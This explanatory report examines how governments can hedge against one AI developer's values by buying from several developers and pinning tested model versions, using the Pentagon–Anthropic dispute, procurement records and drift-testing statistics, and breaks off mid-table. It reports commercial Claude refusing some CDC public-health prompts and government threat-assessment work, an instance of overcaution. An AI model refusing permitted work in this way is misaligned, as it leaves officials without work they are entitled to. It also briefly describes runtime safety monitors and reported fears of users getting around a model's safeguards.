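# Buying AI Advisers from Several Developers and Fixing Their Versions: Two Hedges Against One Developer's Values

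## How a developer's choices reach a government's AI adviser

An AI adviser is a language model that helps officials prepare for a decision by summarising or analysing reports, drafting plans or weighing options. Governments seldom train these models themselves and instead license them from a few private companies. Four of these companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Less than a year later the department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, moved to exclude one of the four, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in a dispute over two limits on military use that the company would not drop.

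A government can try to limit its dependence on one company's judgment in two ways. It can buy from several developers, so that no single company shapes every answer, and it can keep using a model version it has tested until a replacement passes the same checks. How much protection either gives depends on how a company's choices affect the text that officials read.

### What a language model is, and where it runs

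A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question asked twice can get different answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which tends to make them more accurate on hard tasks but slower and more expensive (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Code Smells*).

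The probabilities come from the weights, often many billions of numbers, which the program combines with the question by multiplication and addition. The developer sets the weights by training the model in two stages. In the first, computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gradually gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. In the second, the developer trains the model on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, which shape its tone and its tendency to follow instructions and decline certain requests. The weights do not change after training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their flagship models private.

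Developers release new weights every few months. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version. An alias is a general product name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot at any time, so software that requests the alias gets whichever snapshot it points to that day. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues list failing to name a fixed version as one of nine poor coding practices in software built on language models.

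Several organisations usually stand between the file of model weights and an official's screen. A cloud host such as Amazon runs the model in its data centres, and a contractor often builds the application that the official opens. Everything between the weights and the user is called the serving layer, and the official sees almost none of it. It consists of hidden instructions that precede every question, filters on questions and answers, the setting for how long the model reasons, and the software and hardware underneath.

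Who controls the serving layer depends largely on the network. On the open internet, a ministry uses much the same service as any paying customer, and the company running the machines can change the set-up from one hour to the next. A government cloud consists of separate data centres, authorised for official data, where a host runs commercial models. In the United States, authorisation goes through FedRAMP, a federal vetting programme. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. Somebody has to bring the weights in, and the copy then runs on machines that the developer cannot reach from outside. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*, a trade-press article, points out that the isolation that prevents tampering can also prevent a vendor from fixing a fault.

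### Four routes into one answer

Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry tells a model that a hostile state has moved two brigades up to an ally's border, and asks it to list four possible responses, rank them, and give the main risk of each. Models already do similar work. Anthropic, in its public statement on the dispute, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. A developer's choices can affect the analyst's list through training, the serving layer and rules of use, updates, and withdrawal.

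Training gives a model leanings before anyone at the ministry uses it. Those leanings affect which option it lists first, how often it includes a show of force, and whether it will compare air strikes or refuse to. The analyst will notice a refusal, but she is much less likely to notice that the model ranks sanctions above reinforcement in seventy runs out of a hundred, because in any single run the ranking looks like a judgment about the crisis.

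It is most useful to define a model's values as tendencies of this kind, because a tester can count them over many answers. They can differ from the principles a company publishes. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its exclusion. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that a model's responses can diverge from its trainers' goals, or carry over skewed judgments from the training data. A company may publish a charter that emphasizes restraint and still ship a model that ranks escalation first, and the reverse can also happen.

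The same order contains the best-documented case of a developer's settings getting in the way of official work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, attributed the refusals to the CDC using that version instead of one tailored for government. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and the companies delivering the model to allow uses suited to a public-health agency. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or that it disliked the remedy. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave more weight to what seems to be the same episode when it ruled for the Pentagon in the other lawsuit in September 2026. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope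 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note from the law firm Steptoe, the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency as part of the evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable.

On either reading, limits that Anthropic had chosen for the general public were applied in a government office, where they fitted badly. It is less clear whether the refusals came from the weights, as trained habits of declining, or from a filter around the weights. Lin mentions no retraining when describing the remedy, which suggests to me that at least some of the cause lay outside the weights.

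 The distinction matters in practice, since a filter can come off in an afternoon and a trained habit cannot.

The difference between the commercial Claude and Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic offers to national-security customers, shows how much the serving layer and the contract can determine a model's behavior. Judge Lin describes three protections on the commercial product: its training, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy in which customers agree by contract not to use Claude for certain applications. Her description rests largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut.

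The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, which works under looser arrangements, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block or change an answer. As of January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in force throughout. They bind only by contract, since Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see what the department does with the model. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that sides with the Pentagon, reports that the appeals record includes refusals over threat assessments,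 classified documents and intercepted material, and that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to take on more national-security work.

The border analyst wants something close to a threat assessment, so it matters which edition of the model she uses. A safeguard on the commercial model might cut off an answer that dwells on strike options. With Claude Gov, no Anthropic filter can intervene and the usage policy allows the request, so any remaining reluctance comes from the model's weights. The contract governs which jobs her ministry may give the model more than what the model writes. An office that connected the model to a weapon that chooses its own targets would be in breach even if the software worked.

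Developers do not make every choice in the serving layer. The contractor that builds the application may write the hidden instructions, and a line asking for "measured, balanced options" could pull the analyst's list towards the middle whichever company's model the application uses. Accidents also happen in this layer. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests, while the interface that customers' software called stayed the same.

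An update replaces the weights, or part of the serving layer, of a system that officials already rely on. On a hosted service, this can happen without notice. Chishti and colleagues describe providers changing weights, safety policies and infrastructure behind an unchanged address, and they call the resulting unintended changes in the model's answers behavioural drift. The analyst might see that Monday's list began with mediation and Thursday's begins with reinforcement. If her software calls an alias and keeps no record of versions, nobody at the ministry can tell whether the model changed or the difference was due to chance.

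Updates to the Pentagon's installed models are slower and easier to see. According to evidence that Judge Lin accepted, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely. Before officials may use the new model, the cloud host and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines and human answers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government has dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once installed. The D.C. Circuit still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

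A provider that withdraws a model usually announces the deprecation in advance, then stops running the version on the retirement date. The analyst's office moves to a successor, and the advice takes on the successor's leanings. Withdrawal can also come suddenly and against the developer's wishes. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a report by Politico, says officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and had spent much of that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull it voluntarily. Anthropic disabled both models only days after their launch. The controls ended on 30 June, by Harris and Cho's account, so an allied ministry that had built its crisis tool on either model would have gone eighteen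 days without it. The customer's own leaders can also cause a withdrawal. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out.

### The two hedges

Buying from several developers means keeping active contracts with at least two companies that train their own models. Buying one model through two cloud hosts does not count, nor does buying two applications built on the same model. A government can ask both models the border question and compare the lists, or use one from day to day and keep the other ready.

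Holding a tested version, or version pinning, means that a system calls one named snapshot, never an alias, and that its operator must approve any change after an acceptance test, a fixed set of questions with pass marks. For the analyst's tool, the test might be fifty invented border crises, with limits on how often the model refuses and how often it ranks force first. In a stronger form of pinning, the government also has the weights on its own machines, either because the model is open-weight or because the contract provides for a copy.

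| Route | Buying from several developers | Holding a tested version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Exposes leanings peculiar to one model; leaves open those that the models share | Keeps the leanings steady, good or bad; the acceptance test catches only what it asks about |
| Serving layer and usage rules | Offers a choice of rules; leaves open a host or contractor that sets the same instructions for every model | Fixes the weights; leaves open filters, hidden instructions and contract terms, unless the government runs the serving layer itself |
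| Updates | Limits the damage from one bad update; leaves each developer free to change its own model | Makes a new version wait for approval; leaves open changes around the weights |
| Withdrawal or retirement | Provides a substitute, whose advice may differ | Lasts until the host stops running the snapshot; a copy on the government's own machines can last longer |

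## The case for buying from several developers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four rival developers within a month. The office that made the awards gave reasons other than hedging against any one developer, though the agreements look like such a hedge. Early in 2026 only one of the four companies had a model in use on the department's classified cloud. The case for buying from several developers is still serious, but it rests on four separate claims, each of which requires something different of the buyer.

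### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread data and AI tools through the department. It signed with OpenAI first, in an agreement valued at $200 million and listed in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each with a $200 million ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. CDAO announced only three awards that day, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

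A ceiling is the most the buyer may spend under an agreement, while an obligation is the money the government has legally committed. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each of the four companies at signing, about one per cent of the ceiling. Across all four, it had committed just under $8 million out of a possible $800 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* also cautions that the $800 million figure assumes the office exercises every option on all four contracts.

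The form of the agreements also limits the Pentagon's commitment. Each is a prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes this as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the rules of an ordinary contract. The buyer pays for a trial version and decides later whether to buy it at scale. Many trials may not lead to a larger purchase. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 but did not know to what extent they had led directly to production.

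HigherGov, a commercial service that tracks federal contracts, recorded in March 2026 that OpenAI's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and that the agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. OpenAI's models also reach the military through other contracts and hosts, so this figure doesn't measure how much the department uses them.

All four companies received nearly the same one-sentence order: develop prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's administration. CDAO added that it wanted agentic workflows, in which a model carries out steps as well as proposing them. The companies' plans were less alike. Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI, according to GovCon Wire's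 *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, offered to help analyse purchasing data and to help with cyber defence. Google's offer, in TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, included its AI chips, its software for building agents and its air-gapped systems. A supplier studying purchasing data and one providing data-centre equipment cannot immediately take over each other's work.

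CDAO said it made the awards to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI, draw on the companies' technology and talent, give the department more experience with the newest models, and give the companies a better grasp of military needs. It did not list hedging against a developer's values or avoiding dependence on one supplier as reasons. The closest it came to an argument about market power was the Pentagon's plan to pool federal buying power with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The Pentagon seems to have ended up with four suppliers because it wanted access to each of the leading American companies.

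### The lock-in rules in M-25-22

Elsewhere in the government, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already told federal agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The instruction came from its director, Russell Vought, in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, on 3 April 2025. Such dependence is usually called vendor lock-in, in which a customer stays because leaving would take too much time or money, or mean losing too much capability.

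Under the memo, agencies should try products before buying them, in conditions close to their own networks, and look for anything that would make leaving expensive later. When inviting bids, they should generally ask for portable data and models, clear licences, open prices and a commitment to pass on knowledge. The contract must contain protections against lock-in, which can include rights to the code and models the vendor produces under it. Once an agency decides not to renew, it should agree with the vendor on the format of its data, the date access ends and a plan for moving everything out. OMB also suggested favouring vendors that avoid minimum-spend requirements, exclusive discounts and other arrangements that steer a customer's whole budget to one company.

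Under these terms, the border analyst's ministry could keep its documents, test questions, record of past answers and application code when it left a developer, but it probably could not keep the model. A right to models produced under a contract would not ordinarily cover a general model that the developer trained beforehand and licenses to everyone, so the ministry would still have to find another adviser and learn how it behaves.

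The memo also touches on the other hedge, fixing versions. OMB encouraged agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one falls short.

M-25-22 did not govern the Pentagon's four awards. It covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, so from the end of September 2025. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, broadly the systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence, command and weapons. Even where the memo applies, an agency can follow every lock-in rule with a single supplier, because the rules make switching suppliers cheaper but do not require a replacement to be ready.

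### Continuity

The simplest claim for several suppliers is that work continues when one of them fails, quits or becomes unlawful to use. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, made this claim about itself in March 2026, days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that the company would look to other providers and expected "minimal impacts", because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work". (LLM stands for large language model.)

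That forecast came from a contractor with a strong reason to reassure its main customer, and it included no figures, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A model can become unavailable for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In 2026, Trump's order removed Claude from federal agencies over contract terms, and export controls took two newer Anthropic models offline. Neither measure affected OpenAI's or Google's models, so an office already running a second developer's model could have switched its work to that one.

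The substitute has to be ready before the original fails. It has to run on the same network, with permission to read the same documents, and the staff have to know how to use it. It also has to be unaffected by whatever brought the original down. Two models in one company's data centres can both go offline in the same outage. A contractor's application that connects to only one of the models will need rewriting before it can use the other.

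### Bargaining power

A buyer with alternatives can refuse terms it dislikes. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, made this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when they met on 24 February 2026 to discuss the company's two limits on military use. According to a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", and that those vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Judge Rita Lin summarised the declaration in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

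For Hegseth, the issue is who decides. Military officers answer to elected leaders, and a company that can forbid a lawful use has acquired some of those leaders' authority without the same accountability. The Pentagon similarly objected in March to a vendor that would "insert itself into the chain of command". Having several suppliers answers that worry because the department can buy elsewhere without having to persuade the reluctant one. In the lawsuit, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the measures that went beyond ending its contracts, but wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted that the department could stop using Claude and look for a vendor that allows all lawful uses.

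According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Hegseth also said at the meeting that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence in the other vendors, because a buyer with equally good alternatives has little need to compel anyone. The threat may have been a negotiating tactic, but it suggests that the department would have found it difficult to give up Claude.

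The alternatives also came with conditions. Three days after the meeting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models in classified military systems. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it later had to amend the agreement.

The Pentagon's spending gave it little leverage over developers, at least through the 2025 awards. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025. The full $200 million ceiling would have been two per cent of one year's revenue, and the obligated sum 0.02 per cent. A developer could afford to lose either amount. The department's real pressure on Anthropic came from its power as a government. Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from every federal agency and from anyone affiliated with the department. A private customer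 could not make that threat, however many suppliers it had.

### A second opinion

An official can put the same question to two developers' models with little effort, and disagreement between them serves as a warning. If one model ranks sanctions first and the other ranks reinforcement first, a border analyst learns that the ranking depends on something beyond the facts she supplied. She could not have learned this from one answer, though she still has to work out which ranking is better.

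Buying from several developers helps less if their models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each overlook a promising offer of mediation in 10 crises out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it in only 1 crisis, and in 18 the analyst will see one list with mediation and one without. But if each model overlooks the offer in six out of ten of the crises where the other does, both will miss it in 6 crises, and the analyst will see the lists disagree about it in only 8. The second model has then cut the number of missed offers only from 10 to 6, and the analyst may feel reassured when the lists agree.

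Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors. They matter more than the number of suppliers. The value of the second opinion depends on whether commercial models share these errors, which is an empirical question.

After the Pentagon added two assistants to its internal platform in August 2026, users could compare three systems, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026). But the department's announcements focused on productivity, and giving people a choice of assistants is not the same as requiring them to consult two. An official with a deadline will usually open only one assistant, probably the same one each time. A government that wants second opinions on serious questions would have to require the comparison in its procedures, decide who reviews disagreements, and accept that some work will take longer.

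### No single outlook behind all the advice

The remaining claim concerns all the advice a government receives, where one company's leanings can add up even if no single answer looks odd. Suppose that every planning office in a defence ministry uses the analyst's model, which leans towards sanctions. The papers that reach ministers will tilt towards sanctions, and comparing offices will not expose the tilt because all their drafts share it. If the offices divide evenly among three developers, a leaning peculiar to one model affects about a third of the drafts. Unlike a second opinion, this protection works even when nobody asks the same question twice.

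Hegseth came close to this argument on 27 February, when he vowed in a post on X that the military would not be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". He was complaining about Anthropic's contract terms and did not accuse Claude of slanting its analysis. But anyone who worries about a company's ideology shaping its contracts has reason to worry about it shaping the model's training too.

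Buying from several developers to get a variety of outlooks, however, conflicts with using several suppliers as bargaining power. A buyer gains leverage by being willing to drop the company that holds out, but for variety it has to keep companies that see things differently. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract the department uses to buy AI services, so the developers who remain all accept the same rule on use. However many suppliers the department adds on those terms, none will take Anthropic's position. The models' answers may still differ, since a contract clause does not change the weights, but the clause narrows the range of companies that train them.

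Nationality narrows the range of developers further. All four companies in the 2025 awards are American, and OMB stated a general federal policy of buying American-made AI as far as the law allows. There are good security reasons for that policy, but a ministry outside the United States that bought from the same four would hedge against one company's outlook and remain exposed to whatever the four have in common.

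### Four contracts and one working model

All four claims assume that the government can use the models it has contracted for. At the Pentagon, getting to that point took much longer than signing the contracts. In March, Tiron (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic had "until recently" provided the only AI system able to operate in the department's classified cloud.

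Anthropic had a long head start. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, four months before the Pentagon took up Claude Gov. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. A developer that started the same process at the time of the July 2025 awards and took as long would have finished in January 2027.

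Some evidence suggests that other developers' models were available alongside Claude sooner than that. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud service with OpenAI's models had won approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI's own award, and that Google was already offering air-gapped systems with Secret and Top Secret authorisation. The most likely explanation is that these systems were approved before they were in use. A host may have permission to run a model on classified data before any office has connected that model to its documents and tools. If so, the approvals made it quicker to add a second supplier but did not give analysts a second model they could use.

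Anthropic's position changed quickly after its break with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of Trump's order, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that xAI had reached one for its chatbot Grok. The table shows how far each of the four developers had got on classified systems and on the department's general-purpose platform.

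| Developer | 2025 award | Classified systems | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June | Microsoft's hosted version had approval in 2025; OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February 2026 | ChatGPT Mil, from 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | 14 July | Claude in use through Palantir before the award | Talks on adding Claude ended in the dispute |
| Google | 14 July | Air-gapped systems had authorisation in 2025 | Gemini for Government, from 9 December 2025 |
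| xAI | 14 July | Deal for Grok reported in early 2026 | Grok for Government, from 31 August 2026 |

### GenAI.mil and the suppliers of 2026

GenAI.mil is a website where the department's staff can use commercial AI assistants on sensitive but unclassified material. The War Department (2025) opened it on 9 December with Google's Gemini, the first of several models it planned to offer. Anthropic had been discussing adding Claude to the site since the autumn, and the department first demanded permission for all lawful uses in those talks.

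GenAI.mil, the department's most widely available AI tool, had only one developer's model for nearly nine months. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, 1.7 million people had used the platform by the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. Buying from several developers is supposed to prevent this reliance on one, but the platform launched with a single developer's model even though the department held agreements with three others.

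On 31 August it added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok, a move that Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls long anticipated. This time the department did cite dependence on one supplier, saying in its announcement of Grok that the addition was "eliminating vendor lock and promoting a vibrant American AI ecosystem". It had given no such reason for the awards made more than thirteen months earlier. The claim is fair for ordinary office work, since staff can now switch between assistants on the same site. It does not apply to the border analyst if her reports are secret, because the platform is cleared only up to controlled unclassified information.

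During 2026 the Pentagon also reached agreements with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection AI, but there are fewer independently trained advisers than suppliers. Amazon's cloud carries Claude Gov and Microsoft's carries OpenAI's models, so an agreement with either company may give the government another way to reach a model it already has, or had. That can help during an outage at one host, but it does not add a developer.

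Nvidia mainly makes AI chips, but it also trains models and publishes their weights. Reflection AI is a young American company that set out to build open-weight models. Suppliers like these could strengthen the Pentagon's position in a way that another private model would not, because the department could keep running its own copy of an open-weight model if the developer closed, changed its terms or fell out with the government.

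## The case for holding a tested version, and the case for taking each new one

Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is the surest way to stop it changing, but most government offices rent their AI advisers from a cloud host. To hold a version, these offices need a procedure, the right settings at the host, and a test that can tell a real change from chance. This also takes time, which Pete Hegseth has argued the Pentagon does not have. In January 2026 he ordered the department to arrange with its suppliers for new models to be available for use within 30 days of public release.

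### How an office pins a model

To pin a version, a programmer names a full snapshot in the application's code, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, instead of the alias gpt-4o. The office then turns off automatic upgrades at the host, because a host can move a customer to a newer version, even one who chose a dated version.

From then on, the application stores the snapshot's name beside every answer, along with the question, the hidden instructions and the model's settings. Settings belong in the record because a provider can change the defaults. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and reasoning effort controls how long the model works before it answers. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues count leaving either one unset as a separate coding fault from failing to name a version. If the border analyst's tool leaves reasoning effort to the provider, a change of default could make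 her pinned model answer more hastily, while the log would still show the same snapshot name.

When a new version comes out, the office runs its acceptance test on both the old and new versions, and a named official approves or refuses the change. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends treating a change of model as a separate release and changing one thing at a time. If the office rewrites its hidden instructions on the day it switches models, nobody can tell which change caused a difference. After approval, the office keeps the old version ready for a while in case problems appear in real use.

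All this assumes that the office reaches the model through a programming interface. On a chat site, the user usually sees little more than a product name. Chishti and colleagues ran their tests through Claude's web interface, which showed no fixed version identifiers, so they had to go by the visible model name and the time of day. An official who opens a general assistant on a site like GenAI.mil can't pin a version herself and depends on whoever runs the site to have done it.

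### What an office gains by holding

The most obvious benefit of holding a tested version is that the office can explain why Monday's list of options differs from Thursday's. If the log records the same model snapshot and instructions for both, the cause is either the facts the analyst typed in or chance, and she can run the question another twenty times to find out which.

A log and a working snapshot also let a government reconstruct the advice it received. If a parliamentary inquiry asks, two years after a border crisis, why the ministry's papers gave so little space to sanctions, investigators can put the original questions to the old version again and see how often it leaves sanctions out. If only the successor is available, its answers may not show how the old version behaved.

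People also adapt to a model. After a few months, an analyst may have learned that hers underrates mediation but is reliable on troop numbers, and she corrects for this with little thought. An update can make those corrections wrong, with no warning on her screen.

The best argument for holding a tested version is about who has authority over the advice, and it resembles Hegseth's objection to Anthropic's limits on use. A company that can replace a ministry's adviser whenever it likes can influence which way the advice leans, because it chooses how the new version is trained. If the ministry holds its version, the developer still makes that choice, but a public official has to accept the new version before its advice reaches a minister's papers.

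A frozen model falls behind events because its training data ends on some date, but the office can supply new facts as documents without changing the weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on running language models safely, recommends handling recent information this way and changing weights less often, with tests around each change. It also warns that an out-of-date or poisoned document can produce an answer that looks better grounded because it cites something. So the office has to manage its document store as carefully as its model version.

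### What the hosts let a customer fix

On Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies, a customer picks an upgrade policy for each deployment, meaning each copy of a model it has set up. The deployment can move to a new version as soon as Microsoft makes it the default, or keep its current version until that version retires and then move to the next. The customer can also opt out of automatic upgrades, so that the version changes only when somebody upgrades it by hand.

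Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and customers can try the new version in a separate deployment as soon as it is released. An office that is set to update automatically and ignores the notice could have a new adviser two weeks later.

Once a model is generally available on Azure Government, Microsoft promises to keep its weights and interface fixed, and says that later security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's outputs. A customer must take this on trust unless it periodically reruns its own test questions on the pinned version. The government cloud also carries no preview models, so an office using it will not come to rely on a model that the developer still considers a trial.

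Microsoft lets customers return to the previous major version of a model until that version retires. But according to Microsoft, its government clouds usually offer a single version of each model, and the outgoing version stays for only about 30 days after its successor arrives. A government office that discovers a fault in the new version six weeks after switching may be unable to return to the old one.

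Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, works more like Azure's opt-out. Amazon does not move customers to a new version when an old one is retired, so they have to change their own code before the retirement date. This suits an office that wants to approve every change, provided somebody there keeps track of the dates.

### Holding the weights

All of these settings hold a version only as long as the host agrees to run it. The strongest form of pinning, a copy of the weights on the government's own machines, removes that limit. The government can then rerun any earlier question, write its own hidden instructions and decide which filters to apply. Open-weight licences usually allow all of this. A developer of a closed model might agree to install a copy inside a government's network, but the contract would still determine how long the copy may run.

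The ministry then has to do the host's job, which requires specialised computers and engineers. It has to keep the rest of the serving layer unchanged, as well as the weights. If researchers find a weakness in the model, the ministry has to fix it or accept it. Abbas and colleagues name hardware capacity, maintainability and privacy as the main constraints on organisations that run models on their own premises.

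Open-weight models have also tended to trail the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, so a US defence department could hardly adopt them. Abbas and colleagues suggest defining the area in which a smaller local model is trustworthy, watching for questions outside it, and keeping a way to refer questions to a larger model or a person. A ministry could follow that pattern by holding an open-weight model for routine summaries and as a fixed point for checking how a rented adviser's answers shift over time. The held copy would be useful for that comparison even if nobody thought it the best adviser available.

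### Writing a test for a new version

Chishti and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology set out a procedure for customers who cannot see what a provider has changed in a model. The customer first writes a "production contract", a list of things the system must do, each with a measurable limit. The customer uses this contract to judge the model, and the provider does not sign it. The customer then groups its test questions by what could go wrong and runs each question several times. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's result with its limit, and any shortfall blocks the new version until somebody has reviewed it.

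In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and commit no security violations. They grade each category separately because earlier research found that an updated model can do better on average but worse on particular tasks, which a single overall score would hide.

Chishti and colleagues tested the idea by putting 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times and marking much of the output by hand. Functions for passwords and databases held up across versions, while tasks that demanded a strict format changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. The trial makes it plausible that scoring categories separately exposes faults that an average hides, but it is too small to show how often this happens. They also concede that they chose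 their pass marks by intuition.

A ministry's test is harder to write, because a list of options for a border crisis has no correct answer to check against. Testers can still count outcomes by deciding beforehand what to record for each question. They might record which option the model listed first for an invented crisis, the main conclusion of a summary, or whether the model answered or refused a sensitive but lawful request.

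Abbas and colleagues define drift as the probability that a request drawn from the system's normal work gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old one. Testers estimate it as the share of test questions whose outcome changes, so if 40 of 500 change, the estimate is 8 per cent.

A different set of 500 questions would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin. The usual 95 per cent interval for a share p measured on n questions is

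p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 500, the standard error is about 0.012 and the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true drift probably lies between 5.6 and 10.4 per cent.

### Comparing the old version with itself

That figure does not by itself show that the update changed anything. If the old version, asked about a particular crisis, ranks sanctions first in seven runs out of ten and reinforcement first in the other three, two runs of that version will give different first choices 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A question like this will often be counted as "changed" even when the weights are identical.

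The remedy is to run the old version twice on the same 500 questions before comparing it with the new one. Suppose 25 outcomes (5 per cent) differ between the two runs of the old version, and 40 (8 per cent) differ between the old version and the new. That leaves only 3 points to attribute to the update. If the two comparisons are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.05 points either way, so the interval runs from just below zero to about 6, and the test has not quite shown that the new version behaves differently. With 2,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 4.5 points, and the testers could be fairly confident of a real change. The same 40 changes in 500 would also have been clear evidence of a change if the old version had disagreed with itself on only 5 questions.

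Asking each question several times and recording the most common outcome also reduces the noise, but much of it remains. For the crisis with the seven-in-ten split, taking the majority of five runs lowers the chance of a false change from 42 to about 27 per cent.

The self-comparison has to match the real one closely, with the same number of questions, runs and settings. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose monitoring AI agents at banks by comparing an agent's recent written reasoning with an approved baseline of 500 samples. The recent batch has only 100 samples, so it varies more. When they set the alarm by comparing two halves of the baseline, which vary less, it went off for about 90 per cent of top-tier agents that had not changed, instead of the intended 5 per cent. When they matched the sample sizes, the false alarms in their example disappeared. This was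 a simulation on made-up data without a real language model, but mismatched sample sizes would cause the same problem in a ministry's test.

### Where the changes fall

Suppose now that the ministry had divided its 500 questions into four kinds, and that the changes fell like this.

| Kind of question | Questions | Old version against itself | Old version against new |
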